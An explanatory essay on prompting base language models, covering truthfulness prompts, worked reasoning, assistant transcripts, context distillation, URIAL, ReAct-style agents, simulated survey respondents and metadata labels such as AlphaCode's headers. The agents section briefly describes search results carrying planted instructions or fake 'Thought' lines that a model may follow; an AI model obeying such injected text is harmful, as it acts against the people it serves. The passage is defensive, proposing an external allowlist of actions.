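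### A question that makes no sense

If every question in a document is answered, the model will predict an answer to the next one too, even if the author could not know it. OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt for GPT-3 countered this by making one of its six questions ask for the square root of banana, with the answer "I have no comment."

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, used this prompt as their baseline. Their Professor Smith prompt contained the same six questions, preceded by instructions to take each question literally, research the answer, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The misleading prompt contained three answers by a believer in conspiracies and in healing crystals. The largest GPT-3 gave these percentages of true answers, of informative answers, and of answers that were both:

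| Prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| Professor Smith | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Misleading | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |
| Online chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| Question alone | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |

The 20.4% for the standard prompt is well below the roughly 38% that Andreas gives. Lin and colleagues had also thrown out many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly with this prompt, which puts the prompt at a disadvantage. On the questions they had not filtered this way, its average truth score was 0.28 instead of 0.21, while the professor prompt's score stayed at about 0.59.

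The Professor Smith prompt cut GPT-3's false answers from 80% to 42%, but raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by only 3 percentage points. Most of the gain in truthfulness came from answers that avoided saying anything false by saying little. That gain is still worth having, but a blog post by an unknown "Alex9137" produced at least as many true and informative answers. The misleading prompt cut such answers by two fifths with three examples, so in this test it was much easier to make the model use less of its knowledge than to make it use more.

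The wording of a question is also evidence about what kind of document it appears in. Lin and colleagues made ordinary versions of their questions by changing a few words. GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question was about mops, it answered that they clean floors. "Does the hole get bigger or smaller?" sounds like a riddle, so the manual should put the question in an engineer's terms.

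The user can choose how the author declines to answer. "I have no comment" is easy for a program to detect, but it doesn't distinguish a senseless question from a hard one. The prompts in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* allowed "none" as an answer, which suits lists of facts where an entry can be empty. In a solutions manual, a short explanation is more natural:

Problem 4.2 is to find the boiling point of a torque of 40 newton metres. No solution exists, because torque is a turning effect and not a substance, so it cannot boil.

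Including a problem whose answer says it can't be solved makes the document less likely to be the work of a bluffer, who would answer any question. Too many such problems would make it look like a book of trick questions, and the model might then call the ring problem unsolvable too. OpenAI's proportion of one in six is a sensible starting point.

### Reasoning before the answer

If the first token after the question has to be the verdict, the model must find the answer in a single pass through its network. Reynolds and McDonell compare this to taking an exam without scratch paper. When the model writes out intermediate steps, each step can help with the next. Reynolds and McDonell found that openings such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" were often enough to make the model do this.

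The order matters because writers rarely change their minds halfway through a published explanation. Once a text contains a verdict, its most realistic continuation is a defence of that verdict, whether or not it is right. This happens in one of Reynolds and McDonell's own illustrations, where they gave GPT-3 the function f(x) = x × x and asked for f(f(3)), which is 81. GPT-3 arrived at 27 in its first line of working, then correctly stated that f(3) is 9, but still concluded, "so f(f(3)) = 27".

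janus drew a broader lesson from this. A finished article presents a solution in an order that suits readers, which is probably far from the best order for working it out. A model of limited power that predicts the article from the top has to produce the conclusion before doing the work that would justify it. janus therefore argued that users should prompt for a process of inquiry: a text that leads the model to a useful next question, and from there to another, until the answer is within reach. An attempt at an answer anywhere along the way can turn everything after it into justification.

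This is in tension with the advice to pick a document that reliably contains correct answers. Encyclopedias and journal abstracts are among the most careful texts, but they state their conclusions first. Laboratory notebooks and seminar transcripts follow the order of discovery, but they include failed attempts. A solutions manual is a compromise because it shows tidied-up working before the result. If nobody could yet write the tidy version, a notebook may be better.

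Solved examples with working do not always draw out a model's best reasoning. Wang and colleagues put four worked mathematics problems in the prompt and then added a few opening tokens to the new answer. Opening with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 52.3% to 83.0%. A different opening raised the 4-billion-parameter version from 47.3% to 63.8%, while SmolLM3-3B-Base stayed at about 38%. The worked examples had apparently led the larger Qwen models to use a less effective style of solution than they were capable of. In recent models, the more effective style may well come from machine-written training text, so a human expert is not always the best author to ask for.

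The prompt for the ring ends by stating the problem and opening the working:

> Problem 4.3. A steel ring has a bore of 100 mm at 20 °C. Find the bore at 100 °C.
>
> Working:

Ending the document on "Working:" instead of "Result:" makes the model less likely to write as an author who announces an answer and then defends it. In a good continuation, the author would note that steel expands by about 12 millionths per degree, calculate 0.000012 × 80 × 100 mm = 0.096 mm, and add that to get a bore of about 100.1 mm. The popular mistake is still possible, since an author could do the same calculation and subtract the expansion.

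### Where the answer ends

A base model that has solved Problem 4.3 will usually go on to write its own Problem 4.4. If the document has a fixed layout, the program can stop sampling when "Problem 4.4" appears and take the answer from the line that begins with "Result:". A length limit is simpler but less reliable, because it may cut off the working or let in part of the next problem.

If the model never reaches a result, the user can force one. Reynolds and McDonell stopped the text and inserted "Thus, the correct answer is", which makes the model very likely to name an answer next. They used GPT-3 to calculate, after each token, the probability that this phrase would come next, and inserted it where the probability peaked. Inserting it too early would again produce a premature verdict.

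Even a space at the end of the prompt can change the answer. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so a text that ends in a space seldom continues with a word. Shrivastava and colleagues show that "The capital of France is" leads to "Paris", while the same words followed by a space lead to "1300KM from Spain". They found such a space in the prompts of Wen and colleagues. Removing it improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labelled examples. The prompt for the ring should therefore end with the colon, with no space after it.

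The user can then sample several continuations and take the most common answer. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* combined answers this way and counted numbers within 5% as the same. For the ring, that tolerance would treat the correct 100.1 mm and the mistaken 99.9 mm as equal, so the user would have to compare the changes in the bore instead.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) went further and changed the sampling itself. Its method repeatedly revises a text using the base model's own probabilities, favouring continuations that are likely as a whole. On mathematics, programming and science questions, this nearly matched reinforcement learning and sometimes beat it, with no further training. Both approaches still depend on the document. If most authors of such a manual would subtract where they should add, drawing more samples will make the wrong answer look more certain.

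## Using example dialogues to get assistants, agents and other roles

The solutions manual suits engineering problems, but a user who next wanted a polite letter or a corrected program would need a different document. A transcript of an assistant helping people with many kinds of requests suits all of these, because the assistant's next turn is a natural continuation whatever the last person asked for.

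### A transcript with a helpful assistant

The user writes a few complete conversations, labels every turn with its speaker, adds the real request as a new human turn, and ends the prompt with the assistant's label and a colon. The final label shows who speaks next, and the earlier turns are evidence of what that speaker is like, just as the solved problems were evidence about the author of the manual. The assistant in a transcript could be curt, or could be a science-fiction robot plotting against its owner, but several pages of patient and accurate replies make both unlikely. The model will also write the human's turns, so the program has to stop sampling when the human's label appears.

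Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested a prompt of this kind at Anthropic. The prompt was 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations. Two of the researchers wrote them without much planning, before any of the tests existed. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate, but it never refuses a dangerous request or resists manipulation. The researchers tried the prompt on seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

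Their main test had about 200 items on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other matters. Each item gave a request and two possible replies, and the model passed if it favoured the better one. To avoid penalising long replies, the researchers scored each reply by how much the request raised its probability, log [P(reply | request) / P(reply)]. The prompt improved the results, and larger models did better with it, even on harmlessness, which the prompt's example conversations never demonstrated. This fits the idea that a model groups traits into personas, since patient and careful people seldom help with crimes. But choosing between two replies is easier than writing one, so the test doesn't show how often the assistant would have refused when writing its own replies.

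The models scored best on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation. The honesty items partly rewarded accuracy and humble wording, and they did not account for what a particular model knew. A transcript can even encourage a kind of dishonesty, because human assistants can book flights and a model that predicts an assistant's words may imply that it can too. Askell and colleagues wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, and they doubted that imitation alone would achieve this.

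They also had the models finish 1,000 sentences, half with offensive openings, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and for the offensive openings it did so most in the larger models. However, the prompted models also received a request to finish the sentence in a non-toxic way and the start of a reply promising to do so, which may explain part of the reduction. When the models continued into the human's next turn, they typically wrote a thank-you message, which lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt had.

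The prompt's effect on ability depended on the task. On two tests of Python programming, small models did worse with the prompt, perhaps because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. Some of that gain may have come from a cue for expertise, like the note about two instructors in the manual: in the programming transcript, the assistant said it had tested the function and knew it was correct. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt.

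Most of the 14 conversations in the full prompt added little. Human judges preferred a model given only one example conversation over the same model given the full prompt 44% of the time at 13 billion parameters and 47% of the time at 52 billion.

### Training the prompt into the model

The full prompt filled most of the models' 8,192-token window, leaving about 1,500 tokens for the conversation, and the computer had to process it or keep it in memory each time. Askell and colleagues therefore looked for a way to get the same behavior without the prompt.

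Simply training the model on the prompt teaches it something different. If the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, a model that has just read it predicts 64 next. Training on the list instead makes the model more likely to produce lists that start at 1, but doesn't make it likely to start a new text with 64. Similarly, training on the 14 conversations makes the model more likely to produce conversations like them, whereas the user wants the text that would come after them.

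The researchers' solution, context distillation, trains a new model to match the predictions of the prompted one. It minimises this loss:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ) = Σ p₀(X | C) × log [ p₀(X | C) / p_θ(X) ]

Here C is the fixed prompt, X is the text that follows it, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the new one, which is given X without C. The sum runs over the possible texts X. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' probabilities agree and grows as the new model gives too little probability to texts that are likely under the prompted model. For example, suppose that after a question the prompted model gives 90% to an answer and 10% to another question, while the new model starts at 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.79. If training brings the new model to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04.

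Askell and colleagues put the prompt in front of many samples of text. Half were ordinary pre-training data, and half were questions from the Stack Exchange websites, with the answers labelled as the assistant's. At every position in each sample, they recorded the probabilities the 52-billion-parameter model gave to its 50 most likely next tokens, and the combined probability of all the others. They then trained models of every size to reproduce these probabilities without the prompt. The smaller models therefore learned the largest model's response to the prompt rather than their own.

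The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, though human judges chose them only 46% of the time in direct comparisons. Simple training on the prompt also did nearly as well once the researchers added two example conversations afterwards. Still, with this method, a developer can turn any persona that a prompt can describe into a model's default, using no human ratings and no examples beyond the prompt.

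### Three examples and a description

Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, managed with a much shorter prompt called URIAL. It has 1,011 tokens: a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with answers. One question is about renewable energy, and another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. In the third, someone wants to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the person, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests alternatives. The answers follow ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where appropriate and a short summary.

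The idea came from a comparison of Llama 2 with its official chat version. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had the chat model answer 1,000 requests. At each token, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked its predictions for the next token. The chat model's token was also the base model's most likely token in 77.7% of positions, and was among its three most likely in 92.2%. The models differed mostly on words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The researchers concluded that post-training mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pre-training.

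The comparison favors the base model more than it appears to, because at every position the base model was given the chat model's preceding words. It shows that a base model can continue an assistant's answer, but not that it would start one. The two models also agreed increasingly as an answer went on, as expected if each word is further evidence that an assistant is writing.

OpenAI's models then scored answers to a mixed set of 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for its official chat version. Mistral 7B with URIAL also beat its official version, by 4.63 to 4.44, but the smallest Llama 2 with URIAL scored slightly below its official version.

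Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on more models with MT-Bench, a test that asks a question and then a follow-up and marks each answer out of ten:

| Model | URIAL, question | URIAL, follow-up | Official version, question | Official version, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
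| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 7.14 | 8.78 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the official version on the first question only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both from the original study. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, its score on that question hardly changed, while the official version gained 1.6 points. The early result therefore seems to be due as much to weak post-training in 2023 as to a strong prompt. *RIDE (2025)*, which chose and restyled its examples more systematically, reports that a base model beat its official version on three datasets, but the model was again Mistral 7B v0.1.

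The follow-up scores are probably low because each URIAL example ends after one answer, so the prompt never shows the assistant answering a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 5.55 to 5.68 for Mistral 7B v0.2.

They also found that much of the performance came from how the program picks tokens. The URIAL tests used a temperature of zero, which means always taking the most probable token, and a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. (At higher temperatures, less probable tokens come up more often.) With these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The official post-trained version did about equally well at every setting. So one benefit of post-training is that the model gives decent answers even when the sampling settings are chosen carelessly.

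The content of the examples matters more here than in the judging tasks, where Shrivastava and colleagues got most of the benefit with random labels. When Zhao and colleagues paired each of the three example answers with the wrong question, Mistral's score on the first question fell from 6.99 to 5.04, well below the 6.52 it reached without examples. Giving it the answers without the questions barely lowered the score (to 6.94). A list of good answers still suggests a good writer, but a transcript in which the assistant answers a question about energy with advice for detectives suggests an assistant that ignores what it is asked.

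Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, separated the URIAL prompt into its examples, its description of the assistant and the marks that separate questions from answers. The examples had by far the largest effect. With them, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored at least 4.19 out of 5, whatever else the prompt contained. Without them, the 70-billion-parameter version never scored above 3.81. When there were no examples, adding the description raised the score in every case but one. The description alone raised the 13-billion-parameter version's score from 2.05 to 3.56. The exception was the largest model when it was given the description and a question without the marks. It wrote eight words on average and scored 1.74, lower than its 2.12 with only the question.

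The assistant may not be the best persona for someone who wants an oracle. Huang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. It scored 42.2 as a plain base model, 34.3 with the URIAL prompt and 29.4 in its official chat version. Some of the difference may come from how such tests mark long, conversational answers, but a user who needs only a fact has little reason to ask for that kind of answer.

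### Base models that have already read chat transcripts

GPT-3 and the models that Askell and colleagues used learned from text written before ChatGPT existed. Later models learned from a web that contains many conversations with chatbots, and developers sometimes add more to the training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts (2025)* notes that nobody can rule out that base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output, and treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as comparatively free of such output.

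The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers included question-and-answer pairs from chat training in its pre-training data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared several prompts for the 7-billion-parameter version. Across five mathematics tests, the model averaged 38.2% with the bare question and 23.8% with four solved examples. A template that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering lowered the average to 0.0%. These additions apparently made the prompt less like the text the model had learned from.

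Other recent base models, such as DeepSeek-V3-Base, still behave more like older ones. *From Tokens To Agents (2026)* shows a 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral 3 treating an instruction as text to extend, while the post-trained version answers it. So a user should try the bare question before writing an elaborate transcript. A good reply to a short prompt is also weak evidence that the prompt created the assistant, since the model may be reproducing the manner of an existing chatbot.

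### Prompts that make a model act

An assistant in a transcript can do more than talk if some of its lines are commands that a program carries out. Yao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave models examples in which a character alternates between thinking, acting and reading the result. People wrote these examples by doing the tasks and noting down their thoughts along the way. An invented case, in which a mechanic needs to fit a brass ring with a 50 mm bore over a 50.08 mm shaft, shows the pattern:

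| Line | Text | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | The bore must grow by 0.08 mm. I need to know how fast brass expands. | Model |
| Action | search[thermal expansion of brass] | Model |
| Result | Brass expands by about 19 millionths of its length per degree. | Program |
| Thought | 0.08 ÷ 50 ÷ 0.000019 is about 84, so the ring must go from 20 °C to 104 °C. | Model |
| Action | finish[104 °C] | Model |

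The program stops sampling at the end of each action, runs the search, adds what it finds to the document and lets the model continue. The thoughts affect nothing outside the document, but they influence the next action for the same reason that written working influences an answer. According to Google Research's summary of the work, *ReAct*, reasoning helps the model make and adjust plans, and the results of its actions give it new information to reason about.

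Yao and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. With only one or two examples in the prompt, the models completed more tasks than agents trained with imitation or reinforcement learning, leading by 34 percentage points in the game and 10 in the store. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, completed 71% of the household tasks and 40% of the shopping tasks. On questions that required looking things up, searching Wikipedia helped correct the false statements models make when they reason from memory alone.

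It is less clear that the thoughts caused the improvement. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models (2024)* attributes the gains mainly to the similarity between the examples and the task. If so, the examples work by showing the model what a successful game of this kind looks like, and we should not expect an agent prompted with examples from one game to do well in another.

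The layout of the action line matters because a program must be able to read it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive (2026)* compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions and asked them to choose between permitted decisions. When the prompt ended with the start of a structured data record, the base models put about 90% of their probability on those decisions. With a less structured ending, the share dropped below 10%, and most of the probability went to text that a program couldn't act on.

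An action in a model's output is only a description until something executes it. A model can write a story in which a clerk deletes a company's records, and the company loses nothing. But when a program carries out each action line, the same prediction deletes real files. The model hasn't changed, but it and the program together now choose actions in pursuit of a goal, which makes the combination an agent. The same base model can therefore be either an oracle or an agent, as Bostrom and others distinguished them, depending on the prompt and on what the surrounding program does with the output.

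Executing the actions also adds text to the document that the model did not predict. In a story, the model can make every search succeed, but real searches can return error messages and irrelevant pages. A series of failures is evidence that the character is bad at the job, so a realistic continuation may contain more failures. If the program doesn't stop the model after an action, the model will make up a plausible result and continue as if it were real.

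A page that the search returns may also contain instructions, or even a line labelled "Thought". A base model can distinguish these words from the character's own only by the layout and content of the text. The safest control is a program outside the model that accepts only a short list of harmless actions, which limits the damage whatever the model predicts.

Prompted agents can also supply training data for later ones. Google Research describes using PaLM's successful runs to train versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters, so that people did not have to write thousands of examples. Like context distillation, this trains a model to play a role that first came from a prompt.

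### Simulated survey respondents

A base model can write as many different authors, which makes it unreliable as an oracle but useful to researchers who want to know what the public thinks. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) used base models to reproduce three national surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They considered chat models unsuitable because these gave short, evasive life stories and opinions that leaned towards particular groups.

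They first collected about 10,000 life stories by having a base model answer the request "Tell me about yourself." They kept the wording simple because academic language would have produced better-educated narrators. They then asked each narrator about age, income and other traits several times, which gave a probability for each trait. They multiplied these probabilities to find the story that best matched each real respondent, and added the respondent's actual traits to it. The model then answered the survey questions in order, with its earlier answers still in the prompt.

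To measure the error, Moon and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the simulated answers along the scale, from "very good" to "very bad" for example, to match the real ones. Zero is a perfect match. They compared life stories with short biographies that merely listed a person's traits:

| Prompt | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
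|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| One half of the real respondents against the other | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

The last row shows how much two random halves of the public differ, so it is about the lowest error any simulation could reach. Llama 3's errors with life stories were more than three times as large. Mixtral did worse with life stories than with biographies on two of the three surveys. Stories written in advance to fit each respondent's traits brought Mixtral's error on the third survey down to 0.215, but no kind of story beat the biography on politics. On the food and medicine survey, Llama 3's error was 0.200 for people under 50 and 0.303 for those aged 65 and over. It was also higher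 for other racial groups than for white respondents.

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, that longer stories helped. They had base models answer a series of interview questions in character, and a chat model removed any answer that contradicted the story or switched to computer code or sound credits. On one survey, this filtering reduced the error by 41% for simulated Democrats and 54% for simulated Republicans.

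The simulated partisans were still too friendly. When real Democrats and Republicans rated each other's parties on traits such as honesty and intelligence, they differed by about 1.6 points, compared with about 1.3 for the best base model. A method that had GPT-4o, a chat model, reason about what each person would answer came closer on average for Republicans, at 1.49. But its simulated people agreed with their own side far too much. Relative to the spread of individual answers, its gaps were over 60% larger than the real ones, while the best base model's were at least a third too small.

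Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, found a similar difference in ordinary conversation. They used seven base models and their post-trained versions to write the human's next turn in five collections of dialogues. The base models gave real people's words about the same probability as their own. The post-trained models gave high probability to their own words and much less to what people had written.

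A short description also fits many different people, so a simulated respondent may mention two children in one run and none in another without the model having made a mistake. Kang, Wright and colleagues advise adding each new detail to the prompt before asking anything further. Base models also sometimes wrote turns that did not belong in the conversation, or lost track of what the person wanted, so the researchers had the base model write several candidate turns and a post-trained model choose one without changing its wording. This gave the best overall accuracy and variety in their tests.

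## Asking for a level of skill, and whether it can exceed the training text

Examples, layout and notes about checking are indirect evidence of how good a document's author is. Developers who control the training data can provide more direct evidence by putting a label such as "correct" or "incorrect" at the top of each document. A user can later begin a prompt with the label they want.

In principle, such a label is very strong evidence that an answer is correct. In the earlier mixture of experts, laypeople and jokers, a bare question had a 32% chance of a correct answer. If a label appeared on 99% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, adding it to the prompt would raise that chance to 98%. But this calculation assumes the model can predict which answers would get the label, and a label can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

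### The header in AlphaCode

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe a DeepMind system for programming competitions, in which contestants write programs that a server runs on hidden tests. They first trained a model on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on about 13,000 competition problems with hundreds of human submissions each. Only 27% of the C++ submissions and 47% of the Python submissions were correct.

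In this second stage, a header like this one came before each problem:

> RATING: 1200
>
> TAGS: dp,implementation
>
> LANGUAGE IS python3
>
> CORRECT SOLUTION

The rating runs from 800 to 3500 and measures the problem's difficulty, not the programmer's skill. The tags name methods that may help, such as "dp" for dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones. The last line gives the verdict on the submission, so the model could learn from failed programs without treating them as examples of good answers.

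When AlphaCode enters a contest, the last line of its prompt always asks for a correct solution. The problem's true rating and tags aren't published until the contest ends, so the system fills them in at random, and it asks for Python in half the prompts and C++ in the rest. It writes up to a million programs per problem, discards the roughly 99% that fail the sample tests included with the problem, and submits at most ten of those left. In ten contests with more than 5,000 participants each, AlphaCode's average ranking was close to the middle of the field, in the top 54.3%.

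Li and colleagues added the features of the system one at a time to a version with a billion parameters. These are the percentages of problems it solved with ten submissions, depending on how many programs it wrote first:

| Version | 1,000 programs | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without these labels | 7.7 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| With tags and ratings | 6.8 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
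| With correctness as well | 10.6 | 16.6 | 20.2 | 23.2 |

Tags and ratings lowered the score when the system wrote only 1,000 programs, and the gains with more programs are within the margin of error. The correctness label helped most when there were few programs to choose from. However, the last row also includes a small added network that was trained to classify each submission as right or wrong, so the label may account for only part of the gain.

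A more direct test suggests that asking for a correct solution has a small effect. Li and colleagues took models trained with the label and changed the last line of the header when sampling. Leaving it out lowered the scores, but not significantly. Asking for an incorrect solution reduced the share of problems solved with ten submissions, but not the share for which at least one sampled program was correct. Li and colleagues suggest that the model then wrote more programs that passed the sample tests but failed the hidden ones. The weak effect makes sense because people who submit a wrong program were usually trying to write a correct one, and the two can look very similar.

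### Why random tags helped

The tags clearly affected what the model wrote. In one problem, the program is given a prime number P and must find two different whole numbers from 2 to P that leave the same remainder when P is divided by them. The numbers 2 and P − 1 always work, because both leave a remainder of 1. With the tag "brute force", the model wrote programs that search for a pair, and 9 of about 2,000 were correct. With the tag "number theory", 29 were correct, and 12 of these printed the answer without searching.

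The billion-parameter model solved 13.3% of problems with the true tags, 13.5% with new random tags for every program, and 11.9% with one random set of tags for all the programs on a problem. Li and colleagues conclude that varying the tags matters more than the hint the true tags give.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that only one of 50 tags leads to a working method, and that programs with this tag are correct one time in ten. If the system picks one tag for all 1,000 programs, it has a 2% chance of picking the useful one. If it picks a new tag for each program, about 20 will have the useful tag, and the chance that at least one of those is correct is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This only helps if something can pick out the correct program, as AlphaCode's sample tests do. A user who got 1,000 conflicting answers to a history question, with no way to check them, couldn't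 tell which were right.

Random ratings also did about as well as any fixed rating. Easy ratings generally worked better than hard ones, though hard problems benefited relatively more from a hard rating. The rating describes the problem, so writing 3500 above an easy problem gives the model false information about what kind of solution the problem needs, rather than asking for a better programmer.

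### Web addresses and quality scores

Most web pages aren't labeled for quality, but their addresses give some information about it. Hubinger and colleagues expected an address on every training document to be stronger evidence of a text's source than a claim in the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, putting the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the models would also work without it.

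A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% across ten tests. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The researchers then put the name of a real website before each question, without any solved examples. One was a trivia site and the other was 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts:

| Label in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
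|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The trivia site's name raised the score on every test, even though it contains no answers. Addresses that the researchers made up, such as factquizmaster.com, also helped the model trained with labels slightly, raising its ten-test average with solved examples in the prompt from 56.7% to 57.2%. The standard model barely improved (55.7% to 55.8%). Putting an impressive address at the top of a prompt therefore probably won't help much with a model that wasn't trained on text with addresses in that position. Wikipedia's name made the standard model's text less toxic, but it had a larger effect on the model trained with labels.

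Asking for quality by name has worked less well. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that a classifier had scored for educational value, with 5 as the top score. When they prompted the model trained on these scores with "Quality Score: 5", its average across nine tests rose from 46.6% to 47.0%. A standard model trained without labels scored 46.7%. The data contained only pages scored 3 or higher, so asking for a 5 excluded little bad text, and an educational page can still contain errors.

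Web addresses again sped up training in this study. Training on 60 billion tokens with them gave the same average score as training on 100 billion without labels, but only when the prompt contained five solved examples. The researchers could not reproduce Gao and colleagues' results with the two-stage method, possibly because they used different data and tests.

In the follow-up *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole-number quality scores with scores at least ten times finer. The finer scores sped up training about as much as web addresses did, but using both together brought no lasting benefit. The researchers tested the models with the label left empty, so the result shows that fine labels help a model learn, but not whether asking for the highest score produces better answers.

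Training with labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars, so the researchers knew what kind of source had produced each text. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of source from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. This makes sense, because training does less to teach a model to infer the source from the text when a label usually supplies it. The same weakness may also be why Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi saw no gain without solved examples.

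Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether labels help a model choose between facts it may already know, such as that the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. They trained models on news articles, with or without the web address, country and continent at the top, and then asked the same question about two countries with different answers. Every prompt named the country and continent. The model succeeded on a pair if it ranked the right answer above the other country's answer for both countries.

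Training with labels raised the success rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion. At these sizes, a model's general ability mattered much more than training with labels, since the larger model did far better without labels than the smaller one did with them.

Developers of large models have also adopted the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model trained with a readable label before each text, giving its type (such as code, book or paper), language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict the labels as well as the text. After that, the labels stayed in the input, but the model was no longer trained to predict them. Before post-training, the model could presumably be prompted in the same format to produce a paper instead of a web page.

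### Combining what different people did

All of these labels are meant to steer the model toward the higher-quality examples in its training text. Askell and colleagues worried that a prompted model might only imitate "some interpolation of the training distribution", in which case it would never do better than the examples it had learned from.

janus argued that the limit is higher. On this view, a predictor learns the rules that connect all the records in its training data, and these can support better behaviour than any single record shows. janus's example was the Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that learns from records of agents' actions. Each step in a record has a label, the return, which is the total reward the agent went on to collect. To get good behaviour, the user writes in a high return, and the model predicts the action that would have led to it.

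janus said that this system matched the best methods for learning from fixed records even though its own records were random. That describes only its simpler demonstrations, such as finding short routes from records of random walks. The records in its main tests came from agents that had already learned something. Still, the random walks are enough to show how a model can outperform its examples.

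Suppose one walker goes from a house to a bridge in one minute, then wanders for ten more before reaching the station. Another walker starts at a mill, crosses the same bridge, and reaches the station one minute later. At each place, the user asks the model for the fastest recorded walk from there to the station. From the house, the model predicts a walk to the bridge, and from the bridge it predicts the second walker's direct route. The whole trip takes two minutes, although the only person who walked from the house to the station took eleven.

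Asking for a high return can backfire when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose half the gamblers in the records chose a bet that pays 10 with a chance of 10% and otherwise nothing, while the other half chose a bet that always pays 5. If the user asks for a return of 10, Bayes' rule gives

P(risky bet | return of 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

If the user asks for 10, the model will always choose the risky bet, because the label records what gamblers won, and in these records only those who took the risky bet won 10. That bet is worth only 1 on average. If the user had asked for 5, the model would have chosen the safe bet and collected five times as much on average.

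A prompt for stock tips from an investor who tripled her money last year has the same problem. Each gambler's average over a hundred bets would be a much better label, because luck mostly evens out over that many.

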